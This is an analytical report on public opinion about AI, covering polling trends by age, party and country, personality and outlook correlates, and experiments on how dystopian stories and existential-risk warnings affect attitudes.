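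Young adults have lost most of the enthusiasm for AI that used to set them apart. In 2021, 25% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of people aged 65 and over. By 2026 that 25% had fallen to 11%, about the same as among people aged 30 to 49.

Concern among the under-30s rose by eight points in each of the last two years, and among people aged 50 to 64 it fell in every survey after 2023. Chance is unlikely to have produced either pattern. Margins of error are wider for a single age group than for the whole sample, however, so a change of three or four points is weak evidence of a real shift.

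About a quarter of adults under 30 in 2026 have turned 18 since 2023, but they can't account for the rise on their own. If concern among the other three-quarters had stayed at 42%, about 94% of the new adults would have had to be mainly concerned for the group to reach 55%. Many people who were already adults in 2023 must have changed their minds.

Young Americans have also grown more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI will do for patients' health, according to *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026). This finding comes from the same June 2026 interviews as Pew's latest figures on concern, so it doesn't separately confirm them, but Gallup's surveys do.

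### Why Gallup found an improvement

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who answered "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's figure for concern about AI went from 52% to 50% and back to 52% in the same three years.

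Both series can be right, because they measure different things. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm or good, while Pew asks how its growing use makes people feel. Someone who thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good, and by 2025 thought the harms and benefits were about equal, could still be just as worried about the harms. Gallup would have recorded an improvement and Pew would have recorded no change.

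The later improvement is also measured against a year when people were unusually worried, because Gallup's series begins in 2023, when Pew's concern figure had just jumped. Over the full three years, the national total fell by one point in Gallup's series and didn't change in Pew's.

The polls also agree about young adults. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Young people were becoming more negative in 2025, even though Gallup's national figure was at its most favorable that year. If adults under 30 make up about a fifth of the adult population, the "more harm" share among everyone else must have fallen by roughly 13 points between 2023 and 2025. Pew also found a decline in negative views among people over 50 in those years, but of only five to seven points.

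Gallup and Pew disagree about older people in 2026. Gallup reports that views became more negative in every age group, whereas Pew found concern still falling among people aged 50 to 64. One year's change within one age group is weak evidence, and another round of surveys could easily remove the disagreement. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some support to Gallup's finding that views became more negative in the country as a whole. It reports a March telephone poll in which more Americans than before thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and in education.

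### What the wording changes

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 to find out how much such results depend on the question. They were the polls by Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac, one by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and one that the polling firm Ipsos carried out for ABC News and The Washington Post. All five used probability samples, and in each, more people were negative about AI than positive. Because the questions varied so much, the result can't be a quirk of one survey.

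The size of the negative lead is much less certain. Gallup, which offered a middle answer, found negative views ahead by 39% to 9%, or more than four to one. On Quinnipiac's similar question about harm and good, the lead was less than two to one. A middle answer therefore seems to attract more of the mildly positive respondents than of the mildly negative ones.

In Pew's 2026 figures, nearly six people are concerned about AI for every one who is excited, compared with about two to one in 2021. The change is more informative than the ratio itself because Pew has offered respondents the same three answers throughout.

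Most Americans with strong views on AI see it negatively. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". About four in five held neither view.

Americans agree most about the pace of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too fast, 19% thought the pace was about right, 16% weren't sure and 2% wanted it to advance faster. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll from October 2026 in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The results are close, but two polls from different pollsters aren't enough to establish a trend.

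That level is more than twice the 29% of Americans who told NORC in 2025 that science makes our way of life change too fast. The questions aren't equivalent, since a person could think AI is moving too fast without believing it has changed daily life much. Still, the 35-point gap suggests that Americans' unease about speed is mainly about AI rather than science as a whole.

### Democrats overtake Republicans

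Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats were. In 2021 and 2023 they were about 15 points more likely to be more concerned than excited about it, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) put concern at 50% among Republicans and 51% among Democrats. Concern among Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023, while concern among Republicans had fallen nine points since 2023.

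A year later, 56% of Democrats were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 49% of Republicans. Roser takes these figures from a September 2026 analysis that Anderson and Bishop also wrote for Pew. Only around one in ten people in either party were mainly excited.

Since 2021, concern has risen by 25 points among Democrats and by only a few points among Republicans, whose worry surged in 2023 and then mostly subsided. Fifteen of the Democrats' 25 points came by the summer of 2023, under a Democratic president, so Donald Trump's return to the presidency cannot explain most of their rise, although it had a large effect on their hopes for the country. Young Americans are more likely than older ones to be Democrats, so the shifts by age and by party may partly involve the same people.

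Democrats and Republicans largely agree that AI is advancing too quickly, but they differ a lot on how serious its risks are. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). The Associated Press likewise reported in October that worries about AI "cross party lines". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious in September.

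That 24-point gap between the parties is more than three times the gap Pew found on concern. Some of the difference may come from YouGov's opt-in panel, and some from how each pollster defines party supporters. Pew includes people who lean towards a party, whereas YouGov lists independents separately, so its party supporters are more committed. Even so, thinking that AI is moving too fast is compatible with thinking that its risks are manageable, and many Republicans apparently think both.

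### Europe and the rest of the world

The European Commission found that the share of EU citizens who expected AI to have a positive effect fell by six percentage points between 2021 and autumn 2024, to 55%. Optimism about information and communication technology fell half as much, and expectations about jobs barely changed.

The change in interview method after 2021 may explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it, because it affected too few Europeans. The two surveys are also too far apart to show when opinion changed. Europeans' views may have worsened suddenly in 2023, as Americans' did, or gradually over three years.

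Young Europeans were still among the most hopeful in 2024. Verian found that 67% of people aged 15 to 24 and 69% of students expected AI to have a positive effect, while 41% of people aged 55 and over expected a negative one. Young Americans were also less worried than older Americans in 2024 but turned against AI mostly over the next two years, so the European figures are too old to rule out a similar shift.

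The polling firm Ipsos has run its AI Monitor survey every year since 2022, most recently in 32 countries. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that attitudes shifted suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and have changed little since. Pew's surveys of Americans show a shift at nearly the same time.

Some attitudes to AI have become more positive since then. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly report on AI, includes the Ipsos figures up to 2025. Worldwide, the share of people who thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who said such products made them nervous also rose, to 52%. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in that year, more than in any other country surveyed, and excitement rose by two.

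Hope and worry can rise together in the Ipsos survey because it asks about them separately, whereas Pew asks people which is stronger. By 2026, excitement and nervousness were almost equally common across the 32 countries Ipsos surveyed, and many people felt both. People in Asia and Latin America tended to be more excited, and those in Europe and North America more nervous. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a similar mixture of concern and excitement in Pew's survey of 37 countries, along with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality.

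## Whether a gloomy outlook carries over to AI

Pessimism about the future and unease about AI are both common in rich countries, but the evidence that one causes the other is weak. People's outlook on life is a poor predictor of what they think of AI. Their view of science and technology is a better predictor, but it is a narrower attitude than pessimism about the future and may partly reflect what they already think of AI.

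### Three explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation is that people who expect things to get worse assume AI will be part of the decline. If so, gloomy people should be more negative than cheerful people about AI and most other new technologies. People's views of AI should also shift when their outlook does.

Alternatively, people may be judging AI itself, based on what they have read about faked videos or lost jobs, or on trying a chatbot. In that case a person could easily like computers but dislike AI, or like only some uses of AI, and a change in general mood should make little difference. Worry about AI could also make people gloomier about the future, as some answers to Research!America suggested.

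Pessimism and unease about AI may instead have a common cause, such as insecurity, anxiety or distrust. Someone who distrusts everybody in power has reason to doubt politicians' promises about the country and companies' promises about AI. The two attitudes would then be correlated, but the correlation should mostly disappear when researchers compare people who are equally distrustful.

### Outlook and personality

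The most direct test would be to ask the same people where they think their country is heading and what they think of AI. A search found no study that did this. Pew asks Americans about both subjects and keeps a standing panel of respondents, so it may already have the data.

Psychologists have studied people's outlook on their own lives, which can be cheerful even when they expect their country to decline. Talik (2026), in *The mediating role of positive orientation in the relationship between personality traits*, surveyed 922 Polish adults in December 2023 and measured their "positive orientation", which combines self-esteem, optimism and satisfaction with life. This outlook may carry over to AI, but the effect is small. Positive orientation had a correlation of 0.15 with a favourable attitude to AI, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation in that attitude. If both measures follow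 a bell curve, about 55% of people with an above-average outlook have an above-average view of AI, compared with 45% of everyone else.

Anxious people also seem slightly less keen on AI, though not in every study. Talik found a correlation of −0.11 between favourable attitudes to AI and neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low. In June 2023, Guingrich and Graziano surveyed Americans for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, asking about "p(doom)", a nickname for the probability that AI will bring about a catastrophe. More neurotic and lonelier people were less favourable to AI, while people who were sociable, agreeable or familiar with technology were more so. Hedrih reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (2026) that the 402 participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and that one randomly chosen group chatted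 with a chatbot before answering.

Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". That summer, 52% of Pew's random sample were more concerned than excited about AI. These results are compatible because a person can worry about AI without expecting it to take over.

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, found no clear link between neuroticism and attitudes toward AI. They developed the ATTARI-12, a questionnaire of twelve statements about what people think of AI, how they feel about it and how they would act towards it. They gave it to 298 Americans recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two other traits were linked to attitudes when they compared people who were alike on the remaining traits. A one standard deviation increase in agreeableness, the tendency to be kind and cooperative,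 went with a view of AI 0.29 standard deviations more positive. The same increase in conspiracy mentality, the suspicion that secret groups are behind major events, went with a view 0.22 standard deviations more negative. All the traits, together with age and gender, accounted for 14% of the variation in attitudes.

Other studies give little support to the finding on agreeableness. Talik found no correlation, and *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* reports that agreeable students were more negative about AI. In *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, which covers 253 students in China, agreeable people scored higher on positive attitudes and higher still on negative ones. Perhaps agreeable people just agree with more statements. The ATTARI-12 guards against this by using equal numbers of positive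 and negative statements. In the Chinese study, more neurotic students had fewer negative attitudes to AI, contrary to the usual finding.

Conspiracy mentality is better evidence for a common cause because it is a general distrust that has little to do with AI. But adding it let Stein and colleagues explain only four more percentage points of the variation. A Hungarian study, *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, instead links negative attitudes to insecurity, in the form of a fear of losing close relationships and a need for a secure environment.

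A sense of control may matter too. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that, among 543 people from several countries, those who felt in control of their lives were more positive about AI. "AI pessimism aversion", a tendency to see AI's benefits and neglect its dangers, accounted for part of this link. But the new measure overlapped strongly with ordinary questions about whether people like AI, so this explanation is nearly circular.

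Two studies of students show why it is hard to tell whether pessimism about careers leads to anxiety about AI or the reverse. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* reports a correlation of −0.46 between anxiety about AI and career optimism among university music students. *Artificial intelligence literacy, rather than artificial intelligence anxiety* reports a correlation of only −0.15 among physiotherapy students. If a gloomy temperament produced both attitudes, the correlation should be about as strong in both groups. The difference is more likely because AI can already compose music but can't yet treat back pain, so music students who worry about AI have more reason to worry about their careers. However, the studies may differ in other ways, and neither followed students over time.

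### A sudden change in outlook

If people's outlook determines their view of AI, a large change in outlook should change that view. Donald Trump's return to the presidency is a chance to test this, because as it happened, the share of Republicans who were hopeful about the coming year rose by 46 percentage points and the share of Democrats who were hopeful fell by 45.

Concern about AI moved in the direction expected if outlook affects it, but by much less than outlook did. Between the summer of 2023 and June 2025, concern fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats. Even if the change in outlook caused all of this, a ten-point change in outlook shifted concern by only one or two points. Other causes probably contributed. Republicans' concern had surged in 2023 and may have been subsiding before the election, and some Democrats may have been reacting to the new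 government's AI policy.

Hopes for the coming year change more easily than hopes for the next generation, so long-term pessimism might still have a larger effect on views of AI. But Americans' long-term hopes have also changed without a matching change in those views. The share who expected a stronger economy by about 2050 rose by 11 points between 2023 and 2026, while the share concerned about AI was 52% in both years.

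### Optimism about technology

People's views of technology in general are a much better guide to what they think of AI than their outlook on the future is. Marketing researchers have measured these views since 2000 with a questionnaire called the Technology Readiness Index. It covers two attitudes that encourage people to use new technology, optimism (the belief that technology gives people more control and makes life more efficient) and innovativeness (the tendency to try new things early). It also covers two that discourage them, discomfort (feeling overwhelmed by technology) and insecurity (distrust of technology and of whether it will work properly). A person can score high on both optimism and insecurity. Blut and Wang's 2020 meta-analysis of earlier studies of the index found that these attitudes affect use mostly indirectly, by changing how useful and easy to use people expect a technology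 to be.

The largest test involving attitudes to AI specifically is *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026). It uses provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of those who gave an opinion, 57% said good. Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict people's answers from their responses to nearly 300 other questions. The most useful question was whether science and technology make the world better or worse, which was among the ten best predictors in all 24 countries on at least one run of the model.

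When given a random pair of people, one who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it is bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time. Without the question on science and technology, this fell to about 75%. The drop is small partly because other answers, such as those on education or trust in experts, contain some of the same information.

The strength of the link varied by country. In a group of ten mostly rich countries, including the United States, Japan and Sweden, people who were one standard deviation more optimistic about science than their compatriots were about 14 percentage points more likely to think AI was good. In a mixed group of ten countries that included Kenya and Peru, the difference was eight points. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, there was no clear link.

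An American survey found a similar pattern. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) asked 1,330 adults in May 2024 whether science can overcome almost any problem or just replaces old problems with new ones. After adjusting for gender, education, party and other factors, each step towards the hopeful end of a seven-point scale was associated with 0.22 points more support for developing AI, also on a seven-point scale. That amounts to a difference of about 1.3 points between people at opposite ends.

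This is a kind of carry-over from attitudes toward technology, not from pessimism about the future, since many Europeans think well of science and technology but are pessimistic about the world. The direction of influence is also uncertain. Many people asked about "science and technology" in 2024 must have thought of AI, so disliking AI could have lowered their opinion of technology as a whole.

### From AI in general to military AI

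People's general view of AI strongly predicts their view of particular uses. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026).

The best predictor of support for military AI was the belief that AI would benefit society. A one standard deviation increase in this belief went with a 0.63 standard deviation increase in support, a much stronger link than for any personality trait. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no link with support for the six uses combined.

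Some of this strength may come from the questionnaire. One of the four statements about AI's benefits was that it would help governments plan and manage crises, which is close to a military use. Some people also pick high numbers whatever the question. That might help to explain the odd result that people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest instead that people who consider AI powerful and dangerous may not want their country to be without it.

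The study also measured people's confidence that international rules and cooperation could keep the peace and manage crises, which is close to a view of the state of the world. Support for military AI was slightly higher, by 0.10 points, for each extra point of confidence on a seven-point scale. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that people who see a dangerous world would want better weapons. The result is slight evidence that a hopeful view of the world carries over to AI.

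Still, respondents did not treat all six uses alike. The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular in every country, and moral opposition to such weapons did predict opposition to its use. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, likewise concludes that attitudes depend heavily on what AI is used for. People tend to support AI where it assists professionals, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical where it replaces human judgement or threatens their rights. These differences are compatible with a strong general attitude toward AI, since someone who likes AI may be keener than their neighbour on every use, while both prefer a diagnostic tool to an autonomous weapon.

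### Society and oneself

People are usually gloomier about society than about their own lives. They also expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves, as they would if that habit carried over to AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) gives the February 2026 results by age.

| Expected effect of AI over 20 years | Society: negative | Society: positive | Themselves: negative | Themselves: positive |
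|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 40% | 16% | 31% | 23% |
| Ages 18–29 | 48% | 14% | 37% | 20% |
| Ages 30–49 | 39% | 17% | 30% | 26% |
| Ages 50–64 | 38% | 18% | 28% | 24% |
| Ages 65 and over | 35% | 15% | 28% | 17% |

Every age group was more negative about society than about their own prospects, by 7 to 11 points. Older people were less negative than the young, partly because more of them had no view. Among those aged 65 and over, 29% were unsure how AI would affect them. Only 17% of women expected AI to affect them positively, compared with 29% of men, according to Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026). An Annenberg Public Policy Center poll also found pessimism about society, with 17% expecting AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be positive and 42% expecting it to be negative.

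National totals can't show how many individuals are more concerned about society than about themselves, or the reverse. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about AI for society and for themselves. In this online sample, 43% were more concerned about society, 54% were equally concerned about both, and 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. Personal insecurity alone can't easily explain this pattern, because people who fear for their own jobs or savings should often be more worried about themselves.

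The gap is consistent with a gloomy outlook carrying over to AI, but people's views of AI itself could also produce it. The three biggest worries in Travis M.'s study were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. A person can expect faked videos to damage elections without expecting to be fooled by them.

Views of other technologies help to separate the two explanations. In a YouGov survey in February and March 2026, 77% of Americans thought computers had been good for society, 65% thought so of the internet and 61% of smartphones, but only 29% thought so of AI and 26% of social media. If people simply applied their gloom about society to technology, they should have rated computers and smartphones poorly too. Dislike of new things can't explain the pattern either, because social media is older than the smartphones most people carry.

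The survey also found that, for both of the unpopular technologies, more people reported a negative effect on society than on their own lives. The figures were 43% and 26% for AI, and 53% and 30% for social media. People's general tendency to be gloomier about society may well widen this gap, but it seems to do so mainly for technologies they already have doubts about.

### Comparing countries

The evidence for carry-over looks stronger when countries are compared. Ipsos finds more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America, where people also tend to be gloomier about the next generation. Trust follows a similar pattern. Edelman scores each country out of 100 on how much people trust its main institutions. China scored 80, India 74 and Indonesia 73, compared with 47 for the United States, 44 for Germany and 38 for Japan.

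The pattern is much weaker among rich countries. In Edelman's survey, French and German respondents were far gloomier about the next generation than Americans were. But when Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, concern about AI was most common in the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil, according to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*. Brazil's place on that list also counts against the idea that worry about AI is specific to rich, pessimistic countries. No more than 30% of adults in any surveyed country were mainly excited about AI.

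India offers stronger evidence that pessimism carries over to AI. Optimism about the next generation fell by 13 points there in Edelman's latest survey, and at roughly the same time Ipsos found that nervousness about AI had risen by 14 points. But India is only one country, and among dozens, some are bound to show this pattern by chance.

Countries also differ in many ways that could affect both attitudes. Where incomes have risen quickly, new technology has arrived along with better lives, so people have reason to be hopeful about both. Poorer countries tend to have younger populations, and until recently young people were keener on AI than older people almost everywhere. Online samples in poorer countries lean towards the rich and urban, so they may overstate optimism. People in these countries have also heard less about AI. Futurism reports that about half of adults in Japan, Germany and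 France had heard a lot about it, compared with as few as 12% in some poorer countries.

Even a strong pattern among countries need not hold among the people in them. In Flanders and Nungsari's data, people who are more optimistic about science tend to be more favourable to AI within most countries, but the country averages show the reverse. Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco were the least optimistic about science of the three groups of countries, yet the most favourable to AI. Of those with an opinion, 66% thought AI was good for humanity, compared with 61% in the mostly rich group. The mismatch may arise partly because the averages leave out people who had never heard of AI, and there were many of them in Indonesia and Egypt.

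Country averages also leave out most of the disagreement. In the military AI study, about 95% of the variation in support was between people in the same country rather than between the nine countries.

The link between trust and attitudes toward AI is also more complicated among individuals than the map suggests. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that people who trust their institutions may expect them to manage AI well, whereas people who distrust officials may welcome a machine that could replace them. Their results fit both ideas. In many countries, people with more confidence in institutions were more favourable to AI. But when the researchers sorted respondents into eleven types by their values, the type most favourable to AI, at 62%, was secular and individualistic, with rather low confidence in institutions. If distrust causes both pessimism and unease about AI, it doesn't affect everyone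 in the same way.

### Whether the pessimism is a bias

Most people who worry about AI have ordinary concerns. When Palm and colleagues asked Americans about eight possible harms, the greatest worry was fake photos and audio that could influence an election, which was already possible. Almost 40% were "extremely concerned" about it. Some commentators think people are pessimistic about AI because they have absorbed exaggerated fears. Freethink's *Technology expert tells us why the AI “doomer” narrative is all wrong*, an interview with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes apocalyptic pessimism as fear that grows inside echo chambers. That may be true of some people who expect an apocalypse.

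The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI worry less, as we would expect if worry came mainly from ignorance. Travis M. found no relationship between people's self-rated knowledge and their concern, though hardly anyone in the sample claimed to be an expert or to know nothing. In Sweden, people who knew more about AI were more likely to expect it to change society, but not clearly more likely to expect it to do good. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) divides Swedish respondents into optimists (47%), an ambivalent group (42%), and a small group who doubted that AI would change much. Most of the ambivalent group expected mass unemployment and harm to democracy. People with high knowledge of AI were 2.78 times as likely to be optimists as doubters, but they were not significantly more likely to be optimists than ambivalent.

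AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public. In Pew's 2025 comparison, 56% of AI experts in the United States expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of all adults. 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned. Palm and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which graduate students in computing were also more positive about AI than the public.

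Experts' optimism is some evidence that the public is too gloomy, because experts know better what AI can do. But people who already like AI are more likely to make a career of it, and that career gives them a financial interest in its success. Much of the public's worry is about jobs and elections, and knowing how AI works doesn't make someone an authority on either. Experts also disagree among themselves. In Pew's sample of experts, 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. More than half of both the experts and the public, however, worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

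## What dystopian stories and warnings do to opinion

Reading a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe makes people think worse of AI, at least briefly. The evidence that films and novels have the same effect is much weaker, although many specialists believe they do. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction authors' imaginations rather than from the real state of the technology.

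### How a story could change a judgement

Someone who has often watched machines turn on their makers in films can easily imagine it happening. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, so an outcome that is easy to imagine may also seem likely. A frightening image also leaves a bad feeling, which can affect how people judge everything else about the technology. A fan of *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer system tries to wipe out humanity, might think a medical chatbot is more dangerous and less useful than they otherwise would.

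The American communications researcher George Gerbner developed cultivation theory by studying television. He argued that heavy viewers gradually come to believe the real world resembles the world on the screen. His best-known example was crime, which is far more common on television than in most viewers' lives. The theory concerns repeated exposure over years, so it doesn't predict that one film will change anybody's mind.

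The main objection is that heavy viewers differ from light viewers in other ways. In the 1970s, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found that people in Toronto who watched more television were more afraid of crime. But many of them lived in neighbourhoods with more crime, and the overall link disappeared once the researchers accounted for this. Similarly, people who watch a lot of robot films may already have been unusually interested in dangerous machines.

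The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their general good or bad feeling about it. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks, though they had learned nothing new about safety.

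But people could reach the same answers by reasoning. Someone who learns that nuclear power is very useful might infer that engineers have had good reason to make it safe. The feeling could also result from the judgement rather than cause it. Poortinga and Pidgeon's finding that a general feeling lay behind opinions of GM food has the same ambiguity.

### Which stories about AI seem likely

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports an online survey of 1,078 people in the UK. Respondents who had heard of AI read eight short scenarios, four based on common hopes and four on common fears. They said whether they had come across each one in the media or in conversation, and rated from 1 to 10 how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. The table counts only ratings in the top or bottom three points of each scale.

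| Scenario | Had heard of it | Likely | Concerned | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 51% | 8% |
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 13% | 29% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 45% | 7% |
| AI provides smarter weapons | 30% | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| People prefer AI to human company | 20% | 18% | 51% | 8% |
| AI medicine lets people live forever | 19% | 19% | 21% | 25% |
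| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 30% | 11% |
| AI makes our bodies more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 38% | 8% |

The four best-known scenarios were also the four that most people thought likely. Across all eight, the correlation between the "heard of it" and "likely" columns is about 0.82. We would expect this if hearing about an outcome made it seem more likely. But journalists and scriptwriters may also prefer to write about things that really are probable. Comparing eight scenarios also can't show whether the people who had heard of one were the same people who believed it.

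Familiarity with a possibility had almost no relationship with concern about it. About half of respondents were concerned about AI replacing people, and about half were concerned about people preferring AI to human company, though far fewer had heard of the second possibility than the first. People can apparently find an idea disturbing the first time they hear it.

Cave and colleagues also asked people to describe AI in their own words. A quarter of the 622 answers mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction, most often the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*. The low number is weak evidence that fiction doesn't influence how people see AI, because people often forget where they got an idea.

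### Science fiction and killer robots

Several studies have found that people who watch more science fiction have different attitudes to AI, biotechnology and robots from people who watch less. These correlations can't separate the influence of the films from the tastes of the people who choose them. A simple count of films also mixes friendly robots with murderous ones. The questionnaire in *Great Expectations?* dealt with this by asking which of 16 robot films and series people had seen and whether they viewed the main robot characters as positive or negative. Science fiction is also linked to favorable attitudes, since people more familiar with it tend to be more approving of mind uploading, the imagined copying of a person's mind into a computer.

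In 2018, the American political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to testing whether such stories change opinion. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the questions about films first, so that they would have killer robots in mind when asked about the weapons.

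Reminding people of science fiction made no significant difference overall to their opposition to autonomous weapons, according to the researchers' article in Good Authority. Calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't increase opposition either. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition among the keenest fans.

The link between viewing and opposition is another correlation. The effect of the reminder is better evidence of cause, but it appeared only in a small group, and small groups often produce chance results. The lack of an effect on everyone else is weak evidence that films don't shape opinion, because Young and Carpenter's reminder of films might add nothing if decades of films had already made Americans afraid of armed robots.

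In their own words, respondents gave mostly philosophical, moral and tactical reasons for opposing autonomous weapons, and few mentioned science fiction. Carpenter had earlier found that support for a campaign to ban them was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". She concludes that campaigners are "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) found in three experiments that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. It found no evidence for the common belief that such stories reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they can influence it. These results concern politics rather than technology, but they are a reason not to assume that dystopian stories simply make people more pessimistic.

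### Experiments with real warnings

Recent experiments have tested how news and essays about AI affect opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) examined the complaint that talk of human extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British, for three online experiments in 2024. Some read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

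The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the rating rose by 0.31 points, a smaller share of the range, and the rise was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

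Reading about extinction did not consistently distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, those who read about extinction rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Respondents thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

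These results also provide a rough test of the affect heuristic. If a frightening headline gave people a bad feeling about AI as a whole, it should have made them more worried about immediate harms too. In the first experiment, it raised their rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. In the third, the increase was 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant after correction. Fear of one danger may spread to others, but only slightly.

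Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues had 97 Americans, recruited through Prolific, read excerpts from three published articles about AI's catastrophic risks (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). One compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, participants had a less favorable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

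The evidence that the group's average view of society changed was very strong. The answers were about 147,000 times more probable if it had changed than if it had not, a ratio known as a Bayes factor. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size, so a small change can have a high Bayes factor if it is consistent enough. The Bayes factor for safety testing was about 37. That result is also less reliable because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, which may explain some of the change.

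The articles changed only some of people's views about AI. Expectations about AI replacing human workers hardly changed, and the results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive. The researchers compared this group's answers only with its own earlier answers, and some participants may have guessed which answers the researchers wanted.

Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. Some described AI systems as if they thought and made decisions like people, and others avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. Together with the failure of the "killer robots" label, this suggests that people react more to what a text claims about AI than to its vocabulary.

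Warnings also reach people through public debate, where researchers have less control over who hears them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is based on a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Such a survey can show whether a talk changes its audience's views, but people who attend are probably more interested in the subject than most. Hoes and Gilardi, and Hou and colleagues, avoided this problem by assigning texts to participants, but they measured opinions in the same session, so their results can't show whether the effects last.

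### How many people fear for human survival

Most Americans express some concern that AI could threaten humanity. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. That month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

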